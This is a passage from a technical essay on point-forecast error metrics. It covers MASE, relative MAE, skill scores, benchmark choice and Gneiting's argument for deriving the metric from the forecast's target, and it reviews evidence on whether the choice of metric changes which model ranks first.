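Model B's relative MAE of 0.84 means that its errors were 16% smaller than the naive forecast's, even though its MASE of 1.30 seems to mean that they were 30% larger. Both measures divide B's MAE of 3.25 by the average yearly change, but over different periods. MASE uses the fitting data, where the average change was 2.5. Relative MAE uses the evaluation sample, which includes the fall to 1 and the recovery, and where the average change was 3.875. The naive forecast's own MASE is therefore 1.55, which is higher than B's.

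A MASE below 1 is easy to misread in the same way. *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025), which compares models of death rates in 30 countries, takes it to mean that a forecast is more accurate on average than the naive benchmark. That may well be true of those models, but MASE alone can't establish it, because its denominator comes from earlier data. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) scales errors by past seasonal changes and avoids the mistake by also calculating MASE for the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier.

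MASE also depends on the forecast horizon, because it usually divides by one-step changes however far ahead the forecasts are. In a random walk, the typical error of the best possible forecast grows with the square root of the horizon, so a MASE of about 2 is the best anyone can expect four years ahead. A fair comparison requires naive forecasts made at the same horizon.

Dividing B's MASE by the naive forecast's gives 1.30/1.55, or 0.84, which is the relative MAE again. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that use contextual information, similarly averages MASE within each of 78 groups of forecasts and divides each average by the seasonal naive forecast's average for the same group. *EnergyBench* (2026), which scores day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, measures the model's and the baseline's errors on the same days, so that conditions are the same for both.

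A comparison of forecasts under the same conditions can still give an atypical result. In years 4 to 6, the naive forecast's absolute errors total 21 and B's total 6, while in the other five years they total 10 and 20 respectively. A crash causes large errors in the naive forecast twice, once when the series falls and again when it recovers. B was better in those three years, but in a calmer period its steady shortfall would probably have made it worse than the naive forecast.

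### Averaging over several series

Davydenko and Fildes object to the way MASE combines series. It divides each series' MAE by its naive MAE, then takes the arithmetic mean of these ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts for each series. Suppose a method halves the naive error on one series and doubles it on another with the same number of forecasts. The mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the method seems worse than the benchmark. If the naive method is instead measured against this one, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the mean is still 1.25, so each method seems 25% worse than the other.

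Their alternative is the average relative MAE:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum n_i}$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the ratio of the model's MAE to the benchmark's over the same forecast periods. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 have a geometric mean of 1, so the two methods tie, whichever is the benchmark.

Whether they should tie depends on the sizes of the errors, as this invented example shows.

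| | Naive MAE | Model's MAE | Total, naive | Total, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Case 2 | 20 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 25 | 20 |

The ratios are 0.5 and 2 in both cases. If a unit of error costs the same on both series, the model is 25% worse in case 1, as the arithmetic mean indicates, but 20% better in case 2. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which indicates a tie. It measures the average proportional change, which is sensible for comparing methods in general but a poor guide to costs. Armstrong and Collopy noted the same weakness in relative errors, where cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting one from 10 to 5.

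Davydenko and Fildes tested the measures on monthly sales forecasts for 412 household and personal-care products. Company experts had adjusted 4,779 of the forecasts its software produced. The adjustments reduced MAE by 10%, as measured by AvgRelMAE. MASE also improved, from 0.96 to 0.90, but MAPE worsened from 48% to 57%. For upward adjustments alone, MASE showed no change and AvgRelMAE showed a 4% improvement. In this study, replacing MAPE mattered much more than choosing between MASE and AvgRelMAE.

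The geometric mean has since become common in large comparisons. *fev-bench* (2025) applies it to errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, after limiting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. The limits are useful because near-perfect results on one series can hide poor results on the rest, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. A model with a ratio of 0.01 on one series and 1.5 on nine others has a geometric mean of 0.91, which looks like a 9% improvement on the benchmark even though the model's errors are larger on nine of the ten series.

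For a single annual series, AvgRelMAE is the same as relative MAE because there are no other series to average across. The other objection still applies: MASE becomes unstable when its denominator, the naive MAE, is small. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) say in *Forecast Error Measures* that such small denominators are likely to appear in short series.

### Denominators from a few years

The denominator of MASE is an estimate of the average size of yearly changes. If the changes are independent, normal and centred on zero, its standard error is about 76% of that average divided by the square root of the number of changes. That is 24% of the average with 10 changes and 14% with 30. If the 2.5 in the running example came from 12 changes, its standard error would be about 0.54. A denominator two standard errors higher would reduce B's MASE from 1.30 to 0.9. The ranking of A and B would stay the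 same, but comparing either figure with 1 would mean little.

Skill scores have a different problem in small samples. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considered two equally good forecasts with independent normal errors. The average skill score should be zero, but it is

$$1-\frac{n}{n-2}=-\frac{2}{n-2}$$

An unexpected event tends to affect both forecasts, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ².

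| Number of forecasts | Average skill score, independent errors | Average skill score, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| 20 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 40 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Each of the two equally good forecasts still has the lower MSE half the time. The average skill score is negative because the score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so it falls further when the benchmark does better by chance than it rises when the model does. Wheatcroft prefers the difference between the two forecasts' scores, which has no such bias. The difference works well for one series, where the units stay the same.

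Wheatcroft also finds skill scores based on MAE easier to interpret than those based on MSE. Reducing MAE from 4 to 3 gives a skill score of 0.25, and the forecasts are 25% closer to the actual values on average. Reducing MSE from 4 to 3 gives the same skill score, but RMSE falls by only 13%.

### Which benchmark to use

The naive forecast is hard to beat on a random walk but easy to beat on many other series. Suppose each year's departure from a fixed average is a fraction φ of the previous year's departure plus a random shock. The naive forecast's expected squared error is 2(1 − φ) times the variance of the series, and the best possible forecast's is (1 − φ²) times the variance. The table gives relative RMSE against the naive forecast when the forecaster knows φ and the average.

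| φ | Best possible forecast | Always forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

A relative RMSE of 0.9 would be poor when φ is 0, since always forecasting the average does better, but when φ is 0.8 a forecaster could achieve it only by luck. The historical average is harder to beat than the naive forecast when φ is below 0.5, and easier to beat above that. When φ is uncertain, reporting errors against both benchmarks is safer.

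A trend makes the naive forecast too easy to beat, because it is always a year behind. The fairer benchmark is a random walk with drift, which adds the average past change to the last value. University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of lecture slides, calls this the drift method. For a forecast *h* years ahead, it gives

$$x_T+h\,\frac{x_T-x_1}{T-1}$$

Suppose yearly changes are independent, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The naive forecast has an RMSE of 3.61, while the drift method, which extends the trend using the average of 20 past changes, has an RMSE of 2.05. A model with an RMSE of 2.5 would be 31% better than the naive forecast but 22% worse than the drift method. MASE does not solve this problem, because the trend also inflates the past changes in its denominator. The drift method would have a MASE of only about 0.5 here.

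The drift method has a lower expected squared error than the naive forecast only if the true average change is larger than σ/√*m*, where *m* is the number of past changes and σ is their standard deviation. In this example, that threshold is 0.45. The drift estimate also depends only on the first and last values. If the record in the running example had begun in the year before the table, the estimated drift at the end of year 4 would have been −2.5 a year. The forecast for year 5 would then have been −1.5, when the actual value was 8 and the naive forecast was 1. Users also have to re-estimate the drift at each forecast date to avoid leakage.

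The most useful benchmark is often the forecast people would use if they didn't have the model. Armstrong calls for testing methods against reasonable alternatives, and Davydenko and Fildes compared experts' adjusted forecasts with the software's original ones. For an annual budget, the alternative might be last year's figure plus the usual increase. Analysts should choose the benchmark before they see the errors, because with only eight or ten years to score, even a poor model is likely to beat some simple forecast.

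## The case for deriving the metric from what the forecast should state

Dividing by a benchmark's error helps readers judge the size of a model's error, but someone still has to choose between squared, absolute and percentage error. Gneiting argues that this choice should come before anyone makes a forecast. A forecaster who is uncertain about next year has a distribution of possible values in mind, and a point forecast can state only one feature of it, such as its mean or median. In a lopsided distribution these features differ, and each metric gives the best expected score to a different one. Forecasters who don't know the metric therefore can't know which number to give.

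The idea goes back at least to 1985, when Murphy and Daan assumed that forecasters follow a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the mean. They called a metric consistent with the directive if following it gives the best expected score. But people who ask for forecasts often give no directive. Gneiting quotes a 2009 paper by Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that professional forecasters are asked for their best prediction without being told what "best" means. Some may report a mean, some a median, and others a higher or lower value because they fear one kind of error more than another.

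Stephan Kolassa made the same case to business forecasters in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition. The remedy is to name either the target or the metric in advance. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, named the metric. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that the hub would score point forecasts by absolute error, so teams should submit medians.

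### The best forecast under each metric

Let *Y* be the value that will occur and *f* the forecast. The expected squared error splits in the same way as MSE:

$$E(Y-f)^2=\text{Var}(Y)+\left(E(Y)-f\right)^2$$

The forecast doesn't affect the variance of *Y*, so the expected squared error is smallest when *f* equals the mean, E(*Y*).

Suppose a forecaster scored on absolute error raises the forecast *f* by a small amount δ. The error grows by δ if the outcome is below *f* and shrinks by δ if it is above. Raising *f* therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above *f* than below it. This stops being true at the median, where the two are equally likely.

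With percentage error, raising the forecast *f* by δ changes the error by δ/*y* instead of δ, so low outcomes count for more. The best forecast is therefore the median of the distribution with density proportional to *p*(*y*)/*y*, where *p*(*y*) is the probability density of the outcome *y*. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that this reweighted median is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower.

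In the textbook chapter *Error measures*, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen illustrate this with a die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. Dividing each roll's probability by its value gives relative weights of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.17, which total 2.45. A roll of 1 has less than half of that total, but rolls of 1 and 2 together have more than half, so the reweighted median is 2.

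If a forecaster in the running example had to use the same number for all eight years, 11 would minimise MSE and any number from 10 to 12 would minimise MAE. The number that minimises MAPE is 1, because year 4 has more weight in MAPE than the other seven years combined.

| Metric | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| MSE, RMSE | Mean |
| MAE, MASE, WAPE | Median |
| Mean absolute log ratio | Median |
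| MAPE | Median after reweighting by 1/*y* |
| sMAPE | A value with no name, which has to be found numerically |

Correlation has no place in the table because it ignores the level of the forecasts.

### A lognormal example

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. It is always positive and occasionally very large. If its median is *M* and its standard deviation on the log scale is σ, its mean is $Me^{\sigma^2/2}$. Reweighting the distribution by 1/*y* gives another lognormal distribution, with median $Me^{-\sigma^2}$. The table gives the best forecasts when *M* is 100.

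| Log standard deviation | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.5 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 113 | 100 | 78 |
| 1 | 165 | 100 | 37 |

The forecaster knows the exact distribution in every case, so a poor model cannot explain these differences. When the log standard deviation is 0.5, the actual value exceeds the MAPE-optimal forecast of 78 about 69% of the time. When it is 1, the actual value exceeds the MAPE-optimal forecast of 37 about 84% of the time. The next table shows the expected score of each forecast when the log standard deviation is 0.5.

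| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 43.4% |
| 78 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 38.3% |

Each forecast scores best on one metric. An analyst who saw only the MAPE column might conclude that the third forecaster had a much better model, although all three used the same one.

When the log standard deviation is 0.1, the three best forecasts are within about 1.5% of one another, so the choice between them hardly matters. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) found a similar pattern in simulated data. As an added constant moved the values away from zero, the MAPE-optimal forecast approached the median. The horizon also matters for annual series. If the logarithm of a series is a random walk whose yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the log standard deviation ten years ahead is about 0.32. With a median of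 100, the best forecasts are then 105 under squared error and 90 under percentage error.

### What makes a metric consistent

Gneiting gives Murphy and Daan's idea a precise form. Let *S*(*f*, *y*) be the penalty for forecasting *f* when the actual is *y*, and let *t* be the target, for instance the mean. The metric is consistent for that target if

$$E\,S(t,Y)\le E\,S(f,Y)$$

for every distribution under consideration and every alternative forecast *f*. It is strictly consistent if only the target achieves the minimum. A forecaster who follows the instructions then expects the best possible score and has no reason to shade the forecast up or down.

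A target can have many consistent metrics, and they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Absolute error and the absolute log ratio, for example, are both consistent for the median. Suppose the actuals in two years are 10 and 100. Forecasts of 5 and 100 have a lower MAE than forecasts of 10 and 90 (2.5 against 5), but a higher mean absolute log ratio (0.35 against 0.05). Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, points out that the choice among consistent metrics can affect rankings in practice. Naming the target therefore rules out many metrics but may still leave a choice.

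Sometimes the forecast should state a particular quantile instead of the mean or median. Suppose each unit of demand that the water company fails to meet costs it four times as much as each unit of surplus. It should then plan for a level that has an 80% chance of covering demand. If demand follows the lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, that level is 152. The matching metric is pinball loss, which here multiplies the size of the error by 0.8 when the forecast is too low and by 0.2 when it is too high. A forecast of 100 would score better than one of 152 on MSE, MAE and MAPE, so choosing by any of these would lead the company to plan for too little demand.

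Some targets have no strictly consistent metric. Gneiting proved this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst cases. Kolassa's section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a 2014 result that, in general, the mode (the most likely value) has none either. An average of errors therefore can't properly check a forecast of "the most likely figure".

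### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly a comparison can go wrong when nobody has named a target. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value was the square of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Each day's variance was 20% of the previous day's asset value, plus 75% of the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. A large value one day therefore raised the expected value for the next. The asset's long-run average value was 1. Three forecasters predicted each value one day ahead. The statistician knew the formula and the current variance, and forecast the true conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05.

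| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ actual | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The fourth column gives percentage error as a proportion, so a value of 1 means 100%. Its figures are enormous because many actuals were close to zero. The pessimist, who ignored all the data, had the lowest absolute and percentage errors. The optimist had the lowest error when it was divided by the forecast instead of the actual. The statistician came first only on squared error.

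The statistician did badly on absolute error because he forecast the mean instead of the median. The square of a normal variable is usually small and occasionally large, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and the statistician's forecast was too high on about 68% of days. The pessimist won by only 0.01, but a forecaster who knows everything that can be known should not lose to one who repeats the same number every day.

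Gneiting then added "Mr. Bayes", who had the same knowledge as the statistician but was told the metric before forecasting. He forecast $\sigma_t^2$ for squared error, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ for absolute error and $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for error divided by the forecast. He scored 5.07, 0.86 and 0.75, tying with the statistician on the first and beating everyone on the other two. For percentage error, he forecast 0.0000000001 every day and scored 1.00, far better than anyone else.

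However, the forecasts made to minimize percentage error are useless. Announcing the metric makes a contest fair, but the winning forecast is useful only if the metric suits the user's purpose. The simulated data are also much more skewed than most annual totals, so the simulation shows that rankings can go badly wrong, but not how often.

### Scoring one forecast by several metrics

In *Forecasting*, Kolassa concludes that it "usually makes no sense" to score a single point forecast with several metrics. When the distribution is lopsided, a different forecast minimizes each of the expected MSE, MAE and MAPE, so no single number can do best on all three. The alternative is to derive a separate forecast for each metric. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (2020) did this by using the mean of each forecast distribution for RMSE and the median for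 MAE.

Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. He calls minimising both an "impossible task" because they have different targets. This is strictly true, but population estimates are usually fairly precise. If their log standard deviation were 0.05, the best estimates under the two metrics would differ by less than 0.4%. The conflict matters much more for forecasts of a small firm's profits or for ten-year projections.

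Another difficulty is that forecasts sometimes have to add up, as when regional figures must sum to a national total. The mean of a total is always the sum of the separate means, but medians and reweighted medians usually don't add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two independent series with the same skewed distribution, whose mean is 2.

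| Metric | Best forecast for each series | Sum of the two | Best forecast for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| MAPE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 |

The MAPE-optimal forecast for the total is almost twice the sum of the MAPE-optimal forecasts for its parts. An organisation that requires its forecasts to add up has in effect chosen the mean as its target, so it should score them by squared error.

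### Fitting to one loss and scoring by another

Least squares fits a model to forecast the mean, so scoring the model by MAE or MAPE puts it at a disadvantage. In the lognormal example with a log standard deviation of 0.5, forecasting the mean raises the expected MAE by 3% above the lowest possible value and the expected MAPE by 32%. With a log standard deviation of 1, the MAE is 12% above its minimum and the MAPE is almost three times its minimum. Scoring such a model by MAE may therefore do little harm when the skew is moderate, but scoring it by MAPE can determine how it ranks.

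Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, recommends working backwards from the forecast's use. The user's decision determines the target, the target determines the metric, and the forecaster fits the model with that metric. This approach is sound when there is plenty of data, but with a short record, random variation in the fitted model also matters. Suppose a forecaster estimates a constant forecast from 20 past values, and the outcomes are normal and independent. The mean of those values gives an expected MAE about 1% lower than their median, because the mean varies less from sample to sample. Fitting by squared error, which produces the mean, is therefore slightly better in this case even though the metric is absolute error.

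Hewamalage and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Bermúdez and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to a mixture of MAPE, RMSE and MAE. This produced better forecasts overall than fitting to a single metric, even when only one of the three was used for scoring. Chan and Pauwels (2023) proved that, under mild assumptions, the same weights minimise MAE and MSE when several forecasts are averaged using weights that sum to one, even for many asymmetric error distributions. In a small sample of expert forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment in the European Union, the two sets of weights could be nearly the same. Their proof doesn't contradict Kolassa, because weights that sum to one can't add a fixed amount to move a forecast from the mean to the median. In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues tested fitting models with one metric and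 scoring them with another, and found that the mismatch made little difference to accuracy.

### Objections

Much of the conflict disappears when the distribution is symmetric, because its mean and median are equal, so the same forecast minimizes both expected MSE and expected MAE. The best forecast under MAPE is still lower, at about 96 for a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

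In practice, users often don't know which feature of a distribution they want. Taggart reports that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its staff to forecast daily maximum temperatures without a policy on whether to give means, medians or something else. The forecasts were for the general public, whose needs vary, so no single decision could determine the target. A team at the bureau instead asked which errors people would prefer. Errors of about 1 °C seemed acceptable to the public, while errors of 4 or 5 °C did not, and a 9 °C error was not much worse for the bureau's reputation than an 8 °C error. The team therefore preferred five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C. It also preferred a 9 °C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C.

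| Metric | Five errors of 1 °C | Four perfect, one error of 4 °C | One error of 9 °C, one perfect | Errors of 8 °C and 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MSE | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Mean Huber loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

Huber loss is consistent with both of the team's preferences, whereas MAE contradicts the first and MSE the second. It grows with the square of the error up to a limit, here 3 °C, and linearly beyond that. Its target lies between the median and the mean. The bureau thus found a target without anyone having to name one, although it had only anecdotal evidence of what the public wanted.

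There is also a case for using several metrics on the same forecasts. Another section of *Forecasting*, written by Anastasios Panagiotelis, recommends testing new methods with a diverse set of error metrics. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that Kolassa's argument fails if users need the same forecasts to do reasonably well on all the metrics. Gneiting accepts multiple metrics as long as all are consistent for the same target. Even *Error measures*, which Kolassa co-wrote, suggests looking at more than one metric while remembering that each rewards a different forecast.

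These positions are easier to reconcile if we rank the models by one metric and use the others to help explain the ranking. In the running example, model B has the lower MAPE, but its forecast was too low in all seven of the years it missed. If its forecasts were medians and the years were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. Model A was too high in four years and too low in four, with a mean error of −0.375, so its forecasts could plausibly be either means or medians. Unless someone asked B's forecaster for a deliberately low figure, B's lead on MAPE is a reason to look for a fault in B.

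## Does the choice of metric change which model wins?

Gneiting's simulation and the running example both use invented data, and it is easy to invent data on which two metrics disagree. Researchers dispute how often metrics disagree in practice. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler recommended none of the measures used in the M-competition and the M3-competition, because many measures can mislead. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* argues more narrowly that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose forecasts are too low. In its simulations of data whose scatter grows with their level, the log ratio was far better for choosing between methods.

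In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, however, Koutsandreas and colleagues found that the ranking of methods differed only slightly from one measure to another.

### Armstrong and Collopy's comparison

In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 forecasting methods on 90 annual series and 13 methods on 101 quarterly series. The series came from the M-competition and covered companies, industries, economies and populations. They ranked the methods by RMSE, MAPE, the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE), GMRAE, MdRAE and Percent Better. MdRAE is the median ratio of a method's absolute error to the naive forecast's, and Percent Better is the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast. Each series had only one forecast date, so every ranking summarised errors across many series.

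To test reliability, they divided the annual series into five sets of 18 and the quarterly series into five sets of about 20. They ranked the methods within each set and measured how well the rankings agreed across sets. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Measure | Annual, 1 year ahead | Annual, 6 years ahead | Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
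| RMSE | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| MdAPE | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MAPE | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GMRAE | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| MdRAE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Percent Better | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

RMSE has the lowest average reliability, largely because Armstrong and Collopy pooled raw errors from series of very different sizes, so the largest series dominated. Even so, it was more reliable than MAPE for forecasts of annual series six years ahead. Armstrong and Collopy also estimated how many annual series each measure would need to match the reliability of Percent Better on 18 series, and got 49 for MAPE and 170 for RMSE. These estimates are doubtful because the significance formula they used depends on the number of items ranked, in this case 11 methods, but they entered the number of series.

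One test of validity was whether different error measures ranked the forecasting methods alike. On one set of 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings from two measures was only 0.34, and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE was −0.31. With all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68 and the RMSE–MdRAE correlation to 0.79, so much of the disagreement in the small set was noise. Much of the remaining disagreement came from Percent Better, a measure that ignores the size of errors. Without it, the average for 90 series is 0.80.

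Armstrong and Collopy then rated each measure on five criteria. They based the ratings in the first two columns below on these tests and the other three on their own judgement. Sensitivity means the measure changes when someone adjusts a model's settings.

| Measure | Reliability | Validity | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity | Relevance to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
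| Percent Better | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| MAPE | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| MdAPE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| GMRAE | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| MdRAE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

They recommended GMRAE for adjusting a model, MdRAE for choosing between methods when there are few series, and MdAPE when there are many. They advised against using RMSE to generalise across series. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a survey of the field's main measures, instead preferred MSE and symmetric MAPE for reporting a method's results.

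Armstrong and Collopy acknowledged that this advice may not apply to a single series. In that case, they wrote, the measure should depend more on the decisions the forecast will inform. Their main objection to RMSE, that larger series dominate it, also doesn't apply when there is only one series.

### Evidence that metrics usually agree

In a large empirical study, Koutsandreas and colleagues compared methods by their average ranks. They grouped the measures into percentage, relative and scaled errors, and found that the rankings agreed most closely within each group. Some of this agreement is automatic, since average ranks based on MAE, MASE and relative MAE are always identical. Agreement between the groups is better evidence that the choice of metric matters little.

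A study of model fitting found a similar result. In *Exponential smoothing*, Makridakis and Hibon fitted three methods to the 1,001 M-competition series with different loss functions. In the great majority of cases, the loss function made no difference to the accuracy of later forecasts.

*Foundation or Formula?* tests 26 methods and variants on 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition. Their rankings by symmetric MAPE and by MASE have a correlation of about 0.93, and the same method comes first on both. The rankings differ more in the middle of the table, where one competition entry is 8th by symmetric MAPE but 15th by MASE. Such differences can occur despite a high rank correlation when many methods are almost equally accurate.

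Squared error and correlation agree less closely in a study from another field. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) ranked models that predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. Kendall's coefficient between the rankings by MSE and Pearson's r was 0.77 when the models were scored on 50 genes and 0.66 on 4,000. Ignoring ties, the two metrics ranked about 11% to 17% of model pairs in opposite orders.

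### The TimesFM-3 simulation

In the simulation in *Foundation or Formula?*, the winner seems to depend on the metric. On one seasonal process, the seasonal naive forecast ranked first by MAPE, but AutoARIMA, which automatically selects and fits a standard statistical model, ranked first by MASE on all but the shortest series. The paper attributes this to MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts.

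However, the paper gives one MAPE for all four lengths together and a separate MASE for each length. Averaging MASE over the lengths removes the reversal.

| Method | MAPE | MASE, 24 values | MASE, 48 values | MASE, 96 values | MASE, 200 values | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.029 | 1.021 | 1.005 | 1.053 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.321 | 1.295 | 1.124 | 1.161 | 1.23 |
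| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 2.284 | 1.014 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.27 |

AutoARIMA's average is poor because it failed on the shortest series, which contained only two seasonal cycles. The apparent reversal therefore probably comes from comparing pooled results with separate ones. With the same averaging, the same model wins under MAPE and MASE on seven of the eight processes for which MAPE was defined. On the eighth, the two winners were within 2% of each other on both measures.

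The metric did change the winner on the ninth process, intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values were zero. These are the results for three of the six methods on series of 48 values. RMSSE is the squared-error version of MASE, with a square root taken at the end.

| Method | MASE | RMSSE | Symmetric MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.066 | 0.937 | 84.7% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.962 | 0.718 | 170.6% |
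| TimesFM-3 | 0.708 | 0.774 | 196.2% |

Each metric has a different winner, and the naive forecast ranks last of the six on MASE and RMSSE but first on symmetric MAPE. TimesFM-3 forecasts the median, which is close to zero here, so it does well on absolute error. AutoARIMA's forecasts are closer to the mean, so they do well on squared error. The naive forecast is often exactly zero, which scores well on symmetric MAPE when so many actuals are zero. When the researchers replaced TimesFM-3's median with the average of its nine forecast quantiles, its RMSSE matched that of the best methods, so its weaker result on squared error came from reporting the median rather than from a worse prediction of demand.

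### What averages over many series hide

Two metrics can produce nearly identical average ranks and still disagree on many individual series. Suppose model P beats model Q on 600 of 1,000 series by one metric and on 580 by another. P's average rank is 1.40 by the first metric and 1.42 by the second, but the two metrics could pick different winners on anywhere from 20 to 820 of the series.

*On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023) found significant disagreement between criteria for selecting a model from the exponential smoothing family. The criteria included past errors, cross-validation and formulas that penalise complex models, so the comparison was broader than one between error metrics.

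The method of averaging can also matter more than the metric. *QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on traffic data from the payment company Alipay and reported "remarkable consistency" across metrics. Yet Chronos-2, a large pretrained model, came second by average rank on MAE and fifth by average MAE. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), one almost constant series out of 47 raised two models' average MASE to around a million, because MASE divides errors by the size of a series' past changes, which were tiny in this case. Averaging ranks instead of errors limits the influence of such a series.

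Metrics can also disagree when scores are compared across different series. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series*, examined the results of one weather model at 20 locations. Tasks with a higher correlation between forecasts and actuals tended to have a lower symmetric MAPE within each location, but the relationship was weaker across locations. One likely reason is that temperatures vary little in some places, which keeps errors small but also gives the forecasts little variation to follow. Because the study compares tasks for a single model, it gives no direct evidence about whether the two metrics would rank rival models differently.

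### When two metrics are likely to disagree

If one model has the smaller absolute error in every year, it wins on MSE, MAE, MAPE and MASE, so the choice among them doesn't change the winner. Even if it doesn't have the smaller error every year, a model wins on both MSE and MAE if its absolute errors, sorted from smallest to largest, are lower than the other model's at every position. In the running example, A's sorted errors are lower than B's at every position except the first, where B has a 0 and A has a 1. This is why B can still win on a measure that heavily rewards exact forecasts, such as GMRAE.

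When neither model clearly dominates, chance can produce different winners. Suppose two models are equally good, and let ρ be the correlation between the difference in their scores on one metric and the difference on another. If these differences are approximately normal, the probability that the two metrics pick different winners is

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

Unrelated metrics would disagree half the time. The table applies the formula to models whose errors are independent of each other, of the actual values, and from year to year. The percentages are only approximate for eight years.

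| Metrics compared | Data | ρ | Chance of different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE and MSE | Normal errors | 0.94 | 11% |
| MAE and MSE | Laplace errors, with more extreme values | 0.89 | 15% |
| MAE and MAPE | The running example's actuals, without year 4 | 0.96 | 9% |
| MAE and MAPE | All eight of its actuals | 0.55 | 31% |

A single actual value near zero more than triples the chance that MAE and MAPE pick different winners. Extreme errors have a smaller effect on whether MAE and MSE disagree. These comparisons are between equally good models, so choosing either one does no harm on average. Disagreements become rarer when one model is better by both metrics.

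Other disagreements persist however much data there is. With skewed outcomes, a model that forecasts the mean can keep scoring better on MSE while one that forecasts the median scores better on MAE. A model whose forecasts are always too low can also keep its lead on r or MAPE.

### Which conditions apply to one short annual series

Values near zero are a risk for growth rates, profits and trade balances, but not for a country's population or total energy use. Skewed outcomes are less of a problem for most annual totals than for daily sales, because adding up many days evens out the extremes, but skew matters more for forecasts many years ahead.

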